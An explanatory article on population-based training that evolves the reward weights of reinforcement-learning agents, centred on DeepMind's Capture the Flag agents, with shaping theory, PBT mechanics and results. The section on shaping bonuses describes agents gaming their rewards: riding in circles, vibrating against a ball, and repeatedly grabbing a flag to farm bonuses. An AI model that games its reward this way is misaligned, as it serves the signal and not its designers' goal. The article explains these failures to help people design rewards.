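# Population-based training that evolves the reward weights of reinforcement-learning agents

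## Why an agent may be trained on a reward that differs from its designers' goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. People usually write the rule that produces the reward, but in some experiments they have left part of that rule to population-based training. This automated process trains many agents at once, copies the successful ones and randomly changes the numbers that set how much reward each event brings. In the best-known case, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

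The designers of those agents wanted them to win matches but trained them on a different reward, and no person chose its final weights. They did this because of common difficulties in reinforcement learning, most of which appear in Capture the Flag.

### One result after 4,500 actions

Each team has a flag at its base. A player scores a capture by running to the opponents' base, touching their flag and carrying it home, if its own team's flag is at base when it arrives. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In that time each player takes 4,500 actions, about 15 a second, and each action is one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

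The policy is the neural network that turns what the agent observes, here the pixels on its screen, into actions. After the action at step $t$ the agent receives a reward $r_t$, and learning changes the network so as to raise the discounted return:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, averaged over everything the agent does not control, such as the map and the other players. The discount factor is a hyperparameter, a setting of the training process that ordinary training does not adjust. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network, is another hyperparameter.

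The natural reward for this game is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the match. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Discounting alone can make it almost useless. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a win 4,500 actions away counts for about $2\times10^{-20}$ at the start of the match. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases that to about 0.01, but the agent still faces credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned the result. A player may defend well for four minutes and lose through a teammate's mistake, and the single −1 at the end applies equally to all 4,500 of its actions. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on the match result alone, the agents learned nothing.

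### Bonuses that an agent can farm

The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds frequent small rewards for signs of progress. If $R$ now stands for the true reward of a single step and $F$ for the bonus, the agent trains on $R' = R + F$. In Capture the Flag, events such as picking up a flag are obvious candidates for a bonus, since the game already awards points for them. An event's reward weight is the number that sets how much it counts. The agent's internal reward is the reward it actually trains on, however that reward is composed.

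Shaping rewards can lead an agent away from its designers' goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a numerical example. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a football robot that is rewarded for touching the ball, so it "vibrates"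 against the ball and never tries to score.

In capture the flag, a player might receive 0.1 for each flag pick-up, on top of 1 for winning the match or −1 for losing it. Ignoring discounting, 21 extra pick-ups are then worth more than the difference between winning and losing. The player can grab the flag, get tagged by an opponent, and grab the flag again, collecting the bonus each time without ever bringing a flag home. Discounting makes this worse because it reduces later rewards more, and the match result comes last.

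Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Attach to every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The designer may choose these numbers freely. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Every policy that is optimal with this bonus is then also optimal without it, and the other way round.

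The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

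This is the same equation for the task with the bonus, with $Q^*-\Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

For the flag, the potential can be 1 while the player carries the opponents' flag and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.99$. The player then receives a bonus of 0.99 for picking up the flag, −0.01 for each further step of carrying it, and −1 for losing it. Discounted back to the moment of the pick-up, these sum to zero however long the player held the flag, so the player can't accumulate reward by picking it up repeatedly. A capture also ends possession and brings −1, so any net benefit from capturing has to come from its effect on the match. The bonus does give the player earlier signals, one at the pick-up and another if the player is tagged and loses the flag, minutes before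 the match result.

A match that stops at a fixed time needs one more precaution. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over an episode of $N$ steps and found that almost all of them cancel:

$$U_\Phi = U+\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Here $U$ is the true return and $U_\Phi$ is the return with bonuses. The potential of the first state, $\Phi(s_0)$, is harmless because no action affects it, but the potential of the last state can change which policy is best. A player who still holds the flag when the game ends keeps a bonus that would otherwise have been subtracted later, so in the closing seconds a player may increase its return by seizing a useless flag when the team needs a defender. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. He also reports that other researchers have extended the guarantee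 to games with several learners, where potential-based bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a bad policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task at hand. The internal reward of the Capture the Flag agents is a table of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event that scores game points. Nothing in the table forces a reward for picking up the flag to be cancelled by a penalty for dropping it, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply and the evolved weights can change which policy is optimal.

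### Judging a reward by the agent it produces

One might conclude that designers should stick to potential-based bonuses. The trouble is that the theorem concerns optimal policies, and few agents ever reach one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore put a different question: of all the rewards one could give a particular learner, which produces the agent that does best by a separate measure of success? With Jonathan Sorg they developed the idea further in 2010. In the notation of that second paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the optimal reward is

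$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(\mathcal{E})}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\{\mathcal{F}(h)\}$$

Read from the right, the expression starts with the fitness $\mathcal{F}$, which scores a complete history $h$ of an agent's life. The history comes from training learner $A$ on reward $r_A$ in an environment $E$, drawn at random from the environments in which the agent should do well. The expression selects the reward in the permitted set $\mathcal{R}_A$ that gives the highest average fitness over many such lives.

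Training consists of two nested searches. Within an agent's lifetime, reinforcement learning changes the policy to maximise the expected discounted internal reward, which is the inner objective. An outer search changes this reward across lifetimes to maximise fitness, the outer objective. In Capture the Flag, fitness would be the probability of winning.

The permitted set always includes the fitness-based reward, which is the fitness the agent gains as it acts, so the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments tested whether it does better, using small grid-worlds, which are simulated floors of a few squares on which an agent moves one square at a time.

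In the first experiment, food lies in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, over lives of 75,000 steps. Many of them produced more fitness than the best fitness-based reward, and all of those penalised thirst. Fitness peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone, and only a narrow band of values around that peak beat the fitness-based reward. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents avoided thirst but ate too seldom. Drinking helps an agent eat roughly as picking up a flag helps it win, and it is not obvious how a designer would have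 guessed 0.04.

The second experiment uses a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square. It learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and always follows the best plan according to that model. Fitness is the number of worms the agent eats in 10,000 steps.

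Singh and colleagues let the reward be a weighted sum of two components. One is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so that it is high for actions the agent has not tried lately. The results are averages over 200 sampled environments:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
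|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for its designers' goal, eating worms, ate about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on trying neglected actions as on eating.

This learner's model uses only the current observation, so the agent has no record of which corridors it has checked. After eating at the end of a corridor, it predicts food there again. If it were rewarded only for eating, it would plan its way back and get stuck. The second component of the reward pushes it on to the next corridor throughout its life. A potential-based bonus could not have done this, because it would not have changed the agent's best plan, which is the one that gets it stuck. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based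 Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for the common algorithm Q-learning, such a bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Further experience gradually overwrites those estimates, so they would not provide the lasting push this agent needs.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen internal reward can make up for an agent's limits. Poor memory is one such limit, and an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would have little use for the weight of 0.989. A short life is another, because an agent that will never finish learning needs a reward from which it learns quickly. A steep discount may be a third, since fitness in these experiments counts every worm equally while the learner discounts later ones. Discounting also makes a win worth only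 $2\times10^{-20}$ to the Capture the Flag player, and a reward for captures would give it a nearer goal. Without such limits, the case for a separate reward largely disappears. Singh and colleagues concede that a plain fitness-based reward would do, given enough time, a stable world and a learning method sure to find the optimum. The best reward therefore depends on both the learner and its surroundings.

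The search in these experiments was also narrower than the word "optimal" suggests. The researchers chose the two components of the foraging reward by hand, on the hunch that persistent exploration would help, and used the search only to set their weights.

An earlier simulation left more to selection. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built an artificial world whose creatures had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited one neural network that chose its actions and changed with learning, and a second that rated its situation and stayed fixed for life. A rise in the rating served as the creature's reward. Evolution, rather than Ackley and Littman, set how creatures rated situations, because those whose ratings taught them useful habits lived longer and left more offspring. Singh and colleagues point out that, unlike in their own work, what evolved in 1991 was closer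 to a learned estimate of how promising a situation is than to a basic reward such as the one for eating.

Trying thousands of rewards one after another was practical in the grid-worlds because an agent's whole life took moments to simulate. Capture the Flag has 13 event weights. Even with just five possible values for each, there are about 1.2 billion combinations, and testing one means training an agent over many thousands of matches. Population-based training avoids testing each combination separately by changing the weights while the agents are still learning.

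## How population-based training changes reward weights

Like an ordinary hyperparameter search, population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks in parallel, each starting with randomly chosen hyperparameters, but it also lets weak networks copy strong ones before training ends. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on video games, translation and image generation, mostly to tune learning rates and similar settings. The 2018 Capture the Flag project also applied PBT to reward weights, which are copied and mutated much like learning rates.

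### Train, compare, copy, mutate

Each member of the population has parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside its network, which for a game-playing agent make up its policy), hyperparameters $h$, and a score $p$ on the measure the researchers care about. It repeats five steps:

1. Train for a while by ordinary learning, which changes $\theta$ and leaves $h$ alone.
2. Measure $p$. In the 2017 game experiments this was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
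3. Check whether the burn-in is over, meaning that the agent has trained long enough since its last change. If not, go back to step 1.
4. Compare $p$ with the scores of other members. If it is low, replace both $\theta$ and $h$ with those of a better member. The papers call this copy step "exploit".
5. After copying, change some of the new hyperparameters at random and return to step 1. The papers call this mutation step "explore".

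When training ends, the researchers keep the network with the highest $p$. The members don't have to synchronize their training, since each only needs access to a shared store of scores and saved networks.

Under one copy rule from 2017, an agent in the bottom fifth of the ranking copies a random agent from the top fifth. Under another, an agent picks any other member and copies it only if that member's recent scores are significantly higher in a statistical test. The usual mutation multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2. Burn-in lasted between 1 and 10 million steps, because new settings affect the score only after the network has trained with them for a while.

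The score $p$ can differ from the quantity on which the network trains, and this is what makes PBT usable for rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate it with a toy problem in which the evolved settings are the weights of an objective. The true objective is

$$Q(\theta)=1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$$

It is highest when both numbers are zero, and both start at 0.9. Two workers can read the value of $Q$ but can't train on it. They train instead on a substitute with adjustable weights:

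$$\hat Q(\theta\mid h)=1.2-(h_0\theta_0^2+h_1\theta_1^2)$$

One worker has the weights (1, 0), so it drives $\theta_0$ to zero and leaves $\theta_1$ at 0.9. The other has (0, 1) and does the reverse. On its own, each gets stuck at about $Q=0.4$. Under PBT, the worker with the lower $Q$ copies the other's solution every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of search, and the pair reaches the maximum $Q$ of 1.2.

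Copying alone produced most of that gain, and mutation added only a little. This is probably because one worker corrects one coordinate, and its solution is then copied to a worker that corrects the other. The population can therefore succeed without either worker finding the correct weights, (1, 1).

On real tasks, copying network parameters worked better when agents also copied and mutated hyperparameters, and vice versa. In a 3D maze where the agent has to remember the location of a goal, full PBT with 20 agents scored 96.1. Agents that copied only network parameters scored 74.2, agents that copied and mutated only hyperparameters scored 81.5, and plain random search scored 82.2.

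### A schedule of settings

In a grid or random search, every run keeps its settings to the end, and the researchers pick the best run. Hand tuning and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past results, use finished runs to choose settings for the next ones. These methods usually find better settings, but they need runs to happen one after another. Population-based training changes the settings during training and takes about as long as a single run.

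PBT therefore finds a schedule $(h_1,h_2,\dots,h_T)$, which can use a different setting at each stage of training. Even one setting with five possible values and 20 opportunities to change has about 95 trillion possible schedules, far too many to try them all. PBT explores a few of them by extending the ones that are working so far. In the translation experiment, it evolved one schedule that a person would be unlikely to try, in which the dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off) rose by almost a factor of ten, came back down, and then slowly rose again.

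Jaderberg and colleagues also tested whether the schedule itself mattered. They took the hyperparameters that PBT had reached by the end of training on 3D tasks and trained new agents with those values fixed from the start. These agents did worse than agents trained with full PBT. The test did not involve reward weights, but those also change during training, so a new agent trained from scratch with a finished agent's final weights might do badly too.

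One of the 2017 experiments did include a reward weight. On four Atari games, the agents had two levels, a manager that set directions and a worker that received an intrinsic reward for following them. PBT adjusted the weight of that reward together with the learning rate and the entropy cost, which encourages varied actions. The best agents averaged 181% of human performance, compared with 147% under random search. Because PBT changed all three settings at once, we can't tell from this result how much the reward weight contributed.

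PBT is also greedy, because it judges a setting by the agent's current performance. A reward that produces a useful skill only after a long delay can lose to one that brings a quick improvement, and the copy step then deletes the slower learner. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this makes PBT perform worse than a good hand-tuned schedule. That does not always hold, because the 2017 translation models scored 22.65 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, against 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline. The problem gets worse in small populations. On the Atari game Amidar, PBT scored 1,511 against 1,742 for random search with ten agents, but 3,018 against 2,055 with 80 agents.

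Copying also reduces the number of initial agents that have surviving descendants. In the two experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew a family tree, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. This has to happen eventually if each copy has only one parent, because the number of initial agents with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. Every agent's lineage, the chain of copies and mutations that produced it, then leads back to the same random draw of starting values.

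### The inner and outer objectives of Capture the Flag

For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote the two nested searches as a pair of objectives. Reinforcement learning works on the inner one:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p\mid\mathbf{w}_p)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\big],\qquad r_t=\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})$$

The index $p$ now stands for one agent in the population, and $\pi_p$ is its policy. At step $t$ the game sends agent $p$ a signal $\rho_{p,t}$ that indicates which scoring event, if any, has just occurred. The agent's reward table $\mathbf{w}_p$ turns this signal into the internal reward $r_t$. The sum in brackets is the discounted return over a match that ends at step $T$.

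The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the map, the random seed, the players in the match and the actions their policies choose. A matchmaking rule draws the players from the population and favours those of similar skill. An agent that $p$ would beat two-thirds of the time is about 61% as likely to join the match as one of equal skill.

PBT works on the outer objective, the probability of winning:

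$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p,\boldsymbol\phi_p)=\Pr\big(\text{agent }p\text{ is on the winning side when it plays }\pi_p^{*}\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol\phi_p$ is the agent's list of hyperparameters, and $\pi_p^{*}$ is the policy that results from optimising $J_{\text{inner}}$ with the reward table $\mathbf{w}_p$ and those hyperparameters. The probability is again an average over maps and over players that the matchmaking rule draws from the population. The reward table affects $J_{\text{outer}}$ only through the policy it helps to train, because it isn't used to calculate who wins.

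The equations describe a policy that has finished optimising its internal reward, whereas PBT evaluates policies that are still learning, against opponents that are also learning. Because every match has a winning and a losing side, with ties broken at random, the average probability of winning across all players stays at one half however much they improve. PBT can therefore be used to rank agents relative to each other, but improvement across the whole population has to be measured another way, for instance in matches against fixed opponents.

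### One update in numbers

To compare two agents, Jaderberg and colleagues used Elo ratings, skill scores calculated from match results and best known from chess. They assumed that a team's rating $R$ is the sum of its members' ratings. The chance that the blue team beats the red team is then

$$P(\text{blue wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_{\text{blue}}-R_{\text{red}})/400}}$$

For PBT, the formula compares a team of two copies of one agent with a team of two copies of the other. If the agents are rated 1000 and 900, the team ratings are 2000 and 1800. The difference of 200 gives the stronger agent a chance of winning of $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$, or 76%, and the weaker one 24%. In a one-against-one match, their chances would be 64% and 36%.

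That gap is large enough to trigger a copy, because an agent with a 24% chance of winning qualifies under either reading of the 2018 preprint's confusingly worded threshold. In the preprint, the losing agent copies the better one if its estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%". Read literally, this would let even an evenly matched agent copy. The researchers may have meant that the stronger agent must win at least 70% of the time, which requires a gap of about 74 rating points between the two agents.

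It takes over the policy, the reward table and the hyperparameters. Each inherited value then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The one exception is a setting for the speed of the agent's slower memory, which the procedure redraws from a fixed range. With invented weights for three of the 13 events, the update might look like this:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent before | Weaker agent after |
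|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A | B | A |
| Weight on picking up the flag | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Weight on capturing the flag | 4.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Weight on being tagged without the flag | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

Only the first weight mutated, from 0.50 to 0.40. If the 13 weights mutate independently, there is a 51% chance that none changes and the copy trains on the same rewards as its parent.

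Immediately after the update, both agents have the same policy. The new weight does not affect the copy's actions until learning has changed its network, so the copy has a burn-in period of 1,000 games before it can mutate again. During that period, the copy may become better or worse than its parent, either because it is learning under a slightly lower reward for picking up the flag or because of luck.

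Training lasted about 450,000 games, which allows at most 450 such updates per agent. Even if an agent copied at every opportunity, a given weight would mutate only about 22 times. That is few trials for tuning 13 weights, though 30 agents train in parallel and a useful mutation in one can spread to the others.

### Four versions of the method

Three later DeepMind projects changed parts of this method. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained simple simulated bodies to play two-against-two football. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) did the same with jointed, human-like bodies. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used five-player games in which players collect apples and what benefits one player in the short run harms the group.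 The Capture the Flag settings in the table come from the 2018 preprint.

| | Capture the Flag | Football, simple bodies | Football, humanoids | Social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Jaderberg and colleagues, 2018 | Liu and colleagues, 2019 | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Wang and colleagues, 2019 |
| Agents | 30 | 32 | 16 | 50 |
| Fitness | Elo win probability | Elo win probability | Expected result against a balanced mixture of opponents | Running average of game score |
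| Who copies | The weaker of a sampled pair, with a 70% threshold | An agent with less than a 47% chance against a random other | The agent with the lowest fitness | Less fit members, as in standard PBT |
| Inheritance of reward weights | All from the parent | Each from the parent with probability ½ | A mixture of both agents' values | From a fitter agent or reward network |
| Mutation of reward weights | 5% chance of ±20% | 10% chance of ±20% | Random mutation after mixing | 10% chance of adding or subtracting 0.1 |
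| Burn-in | 1,000 games (4.5 million steps) | 400 million frames | A set amount of play | 4 million steps |

The football threshold of 47% is very lenient. It corresponds to a gap of only 21 Elo points, so an agent's policy can be replaced by one that is barely better, or that only looks better after a run of good results. Liu and colleagues limited copying in two other ways to stop the population from becoming uniform too early. No agent could copy before it had learned from 2 billion frames, and an agent that had recently changed could not serve as a parent until its own burn-in was over.

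Both football projects also used crossover, which mixes the settings of two agents. In the 2019 version, the copying agent took the parent's whole network, but for each hyperparameter it had an even chance of keeping its own value or taking the parent's. With four reward components, it had only a 1-in-16 chance of receiving all of the parent's reward weights. Crossover therefore weakens the link between a good policy and the reward weights it was trained on. The strength of that link matters when judging whether weights spread because they were useful or only because they were copied along with a good policy.

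For the humanoids, Liu and colleagues replaced Elo with Nash averaging, because a single rating misleads when wins are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rock player's Elo rises if more scissors players join, even though the rock player hasn't improved. Nash averaging uses a table of every agent's results against every other to find a mixture of agents that no single agent beats more than half the time. An agent's fitness is its expected result against that mixture. The worst agent then copies a parent drawn at random, not necessarily the best one, so selection works mostly by removing weak agents.

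Wang and colleagues departed furthest from using a table of event weights. Each of their agents received the game's own reward plus an extra reward from a tiny neural network. The network's inputs came from the rewards of all five players, and they evolved its 14 parameters. In one version, the reward networks formed a separate population with their own fitness, distinct from that of the policies.

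### What a mutation can and cannot do

PBT mutates a reward weight by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2, which changes its size but never its sign. Before training agents to play Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues gave positive starting weights to events that help the agent's team, such as capturing a flag, and negative ones to events that hurt it, such as an opponent's capture. They drew the starting sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. PBT could make the penalty for an opponent's capture large or tiny, but it could not turn the penalty into a reward.

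A weight that starts at zero also stays there, because multiplying zero by 1.2 gives zero. The standard points system of Quake III Arena assigns no points to seven of the 13 events. If the researchers had started every agent with those values, the seven weights would have stayed at zero throughout training. A positive weight can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so PBT could make an event unimportant without removing it from the reward.

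Four 20% increases in a row slightly more than double a weight, and three 20% decreases roughly halve it. An increase and a decrease don't cancel, because $1.2\times0.8=0.96$. After ten of each, in any order, a weight of 1 has fallen to 0.66. If both directions are equally likely, the average over many lineages stays the same, but the typical weight slowly shrinks even without selection.

Additive mutation allows a weight to change sign or move away from zero. A weight of 0.05 that loses 0.1 becomes −0.05, and a weight of zero can become 0.1. Wang and colleagues needed this because they wanted evolution to determine the sign, which controls whether an agent gains or loses internal reward when another player does well. In one of their two games, the two output weights of the final reward networks were large and had opposite signs. In the other, one of them was close to zero. They kept the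 ±20% rule for ordinary hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which must stay positive.

The drawback of additive mutation is its fixed step. Adding 0.1 doubles a weight of 0.1 but changes a weight of 10 by only 1%. Additive mutation suits parameters that start near zero and have similar sizes. Multiplication is better when the sign of a weight is known but its size could be anything from 0.1 to 10.

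### Overall scale

Suppose that every weight in an agent's reward table doubles. Each internal reward doubles, and so does the return of every policy. For any positive number $c$,

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi\mid c\,\mathbf{w})=c\,J_{\text{inner}}(\pi\mid\mathbf{w})$$

The best policy under $\mathbf{w}$ is therefore also the best under $c\,\mathbf{w}$. An agent with weights of 1 for a pick-up and 4 for a capture has effectively the same inner objective as one with weights of 2 and 8. Only the ratios matter, so the 13 weights of Capture the Flag amount to 12 independent choices about what to reward.

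Doubling them can still change how the agent learns, because its training objective usually has other terms. In the 2019 football project the agent maximised its return plus an entropy bonus, which pays it for keeping its actions varied. Writing $H(\pi)$ for the entropy of the policy and $\beta$ for the entropy cost, the effect of multiplying the rewards by $c$ is

$$c\,J(\pi)+\beta H(\pi)=c\left[J(\pi)+\frac{\beta}{c}H(\pi)\right]$$

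Doubling all the rewards is thus the same as halving the entropy cost and then doubling the whole objective. Doubling the objective has little effect because the project's learning algorithm, Adam, adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The main result is that the agent has less incentive to try different actions. PBT also evolved the entropy cost, so a lineage could reach the same balance by changing either that cost or the rewards.

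The Capture the Flag agents had more such terms. Besides estimating their future return, they trained to predict rewards, control changes in the picture on their screens and keep two parts of their memory consistent. PBT tuned the importance of most of these terms, but the researchers fixed the weight on errors in the estimated return at 0.5. Because the objective squares those errors, doubling every reward quadruples that term but only doubles the term that improves the policy. A rise in all 13 reward weights may therefore reflect how the network learns best more than what the agent values. Ratios, such as the weight on a pick-up divided by the weight on a capture, are a better way to compare two agents' values.

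The scale of the rewards matters less than usual for the humanoid players and more than usual in the social dilemmas. The humanoid players used a learning rule that looks for the best new policy within a fixed distance of the old one. Doubling every estimate of future reward doesn't change which policy that is, so the overall scale has no effect in this step. In the social dilemmas, the scale of the evolved reward can change the best policy, because the game's own reward always counts once and doubling only the evolved reward changes the ratio between the two.

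Football brought one further complication, because each reward component had its own evolving discount factor:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_j^{\,t}\,r_j(t)\right]$$

In this formula, $\alpha_j$ is the weight of component $j$, $\gamma_j$ is its discount factor, $r_j(t)$ is the reward it gives at step $t$, $n$ is the number of components and $H$ is the length of the match. Over a long match, a component that gives a reward of 1 at every step adds up to about $1/(1-\gamma_j)$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 for 0.9. One component can therefore contribute ten times as much to the return as another with the same weight, so an evolved $\alpha_j$ is hard to interpret without the $\gamma_j$ that evolved with it.

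## What the Capture the Flag agents evolved and how much it helped

Jaderberg and colleagues called their Capture the Flag agent For The Win, or FTW. It saw the game from a human player's viewpoint, at a resolution of 84 × 84 pixels. Thirty of these agents trained together in two-against-two matches, where each controlled one player and could not send messages to its teammate. Indoor matches used a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors, and outdoor matches used one of about a thousand hilly maps, so an agent could not get far by memorising routes. Each agent played about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play.

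FTW beat strong human players, but that alone is weak evidence that evolved rewards helped, because FTW differed from simpler agents in two other ways. It learned in a population instead of against copies of itself, and it had a two-speed memory, in which one part of the network updates at every step and another only once every 5 to 20 steps.

### Thirteen events and their starting weights

The table lists the 13 events that can earn an FTW agent a reward, the range from which the agent's starting weight for each event was drawn, and the points Quake III Arena awards by default.

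| Event | Starting weight in FTW | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 6 |
| I picked up the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 1 |
| I returned the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 1 |
| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 1 |
| Teammate captured the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 5 |
| Teammate picked up the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 0 |
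| Teammate returned the flag | 0.1 to 10 | 0 |
| I was tagged with the flag | −10 to −0.1 | 0 |
| I was tagged without the flag | −10 to −0.1 | 0 |
| Opponents captured the flag | −10 to −0.1 | 0 |
| Opponents picked up the flag | −10 to −0.1 | 0 |
| Opponents returned the flag | −10 to −0.1 | 0 |

The researchers chose the signs of the reward weights and drew their initial sizes log-uniformly, which makes a size between 0.1 and 1 as likely as one between 1 and 10. The published formula leaves unclear whether each of an agent's 13 weights got its own draw. If all 13 shared one draw, each agent started with rewards and penalties of equal size, and agents differed only in that size. Separate draws seem more likely, because early in training FTW already put a large weight on picking up the flag, and mutations of 20% had had little time to build up by then.

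The list does not include winning the match, and the closest item on it is a capture. The match result affects an FTW agent only through PBT's copy step.

The Quake points include no penalties, so a player loses nothing by dropping the flag or letting the opponents score. This makes sense for a scoreboard that ranks human players, who presumably want to win anyway. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on these points has no such separate incentive to win, so it has little reason to guard its base beyond the 1 or 2 points for tagging an intruder and the 1 point for returning a stolen flag.

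### How three of the weights moved

The paper's main figure plots the weights of three events during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both roughly doubled. The caption labels these sizes "relative" but doesn't specify what they are relative to or which of the two tagging events is plotted.

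A plausible reason for the fall in the pick-up reward is that this reward helps most early in training. An untrained agent almost never completes a capture, but it sometimes runs into the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 0.99, so a capture 30 seconds after a good decision is discounted to about 1% of its value at the time of that decision. A reward for picking up the flag arrives sooner and gives the agent something to learn from. Once the agent can find the flag and bring it home, the pick-up reward adds little, and a large one may even encourage the agent to grab flags it cannot carry back.

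The other two changes fit how the agents behaved. Jaderberg and colleagues tracked behaviour by cutting matches into two-second pieces and describing each piece with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent was in its own base and whether it could see its teammate. An algorithm then sorted the pieces into 32 clusters. One cluster, waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, showed up early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, and they connect this with the heavier penalty for conceding a capture.

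That connection is only a correlation. A heavier penalty gives an agent more reason to defend, but the opponents were also improving, and defence is more useful against better attackers whatever the penalty. One could separate the two effects by resuming training from a mid-training agent with only its penalty frozen. If home-base defence still returned, the change in the weight was not responsible for it. The paper reports no such run. It is also unclear whether selection moved the weights at all, since a few chance mutations are enough to double one.

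The figure leaves out the other ten weights. The supplement has a bar chart for each of the 32 behaviours but none for the rewards, even though the experiment's central idea is that agents learn their own rewards. It also doesn't print a finished agent's reward table, so readers can't check whether a capture remained the most valuable event or whether the penalty for being tagged had shrunk to almost nothing.

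### Matches against people

There is much more data on how well the agents played. *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's website by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), plots Elo ratings on a scale where an agent acting at random has about 500. FTW overtook the average human player after about 100,000 games and strong human players after about 180,000, and finished at nearly 1600. An agent trained on Quake points against copies of itself levelled off below the strong human players, and one trained only on match results stayed close to the random agent's rating.

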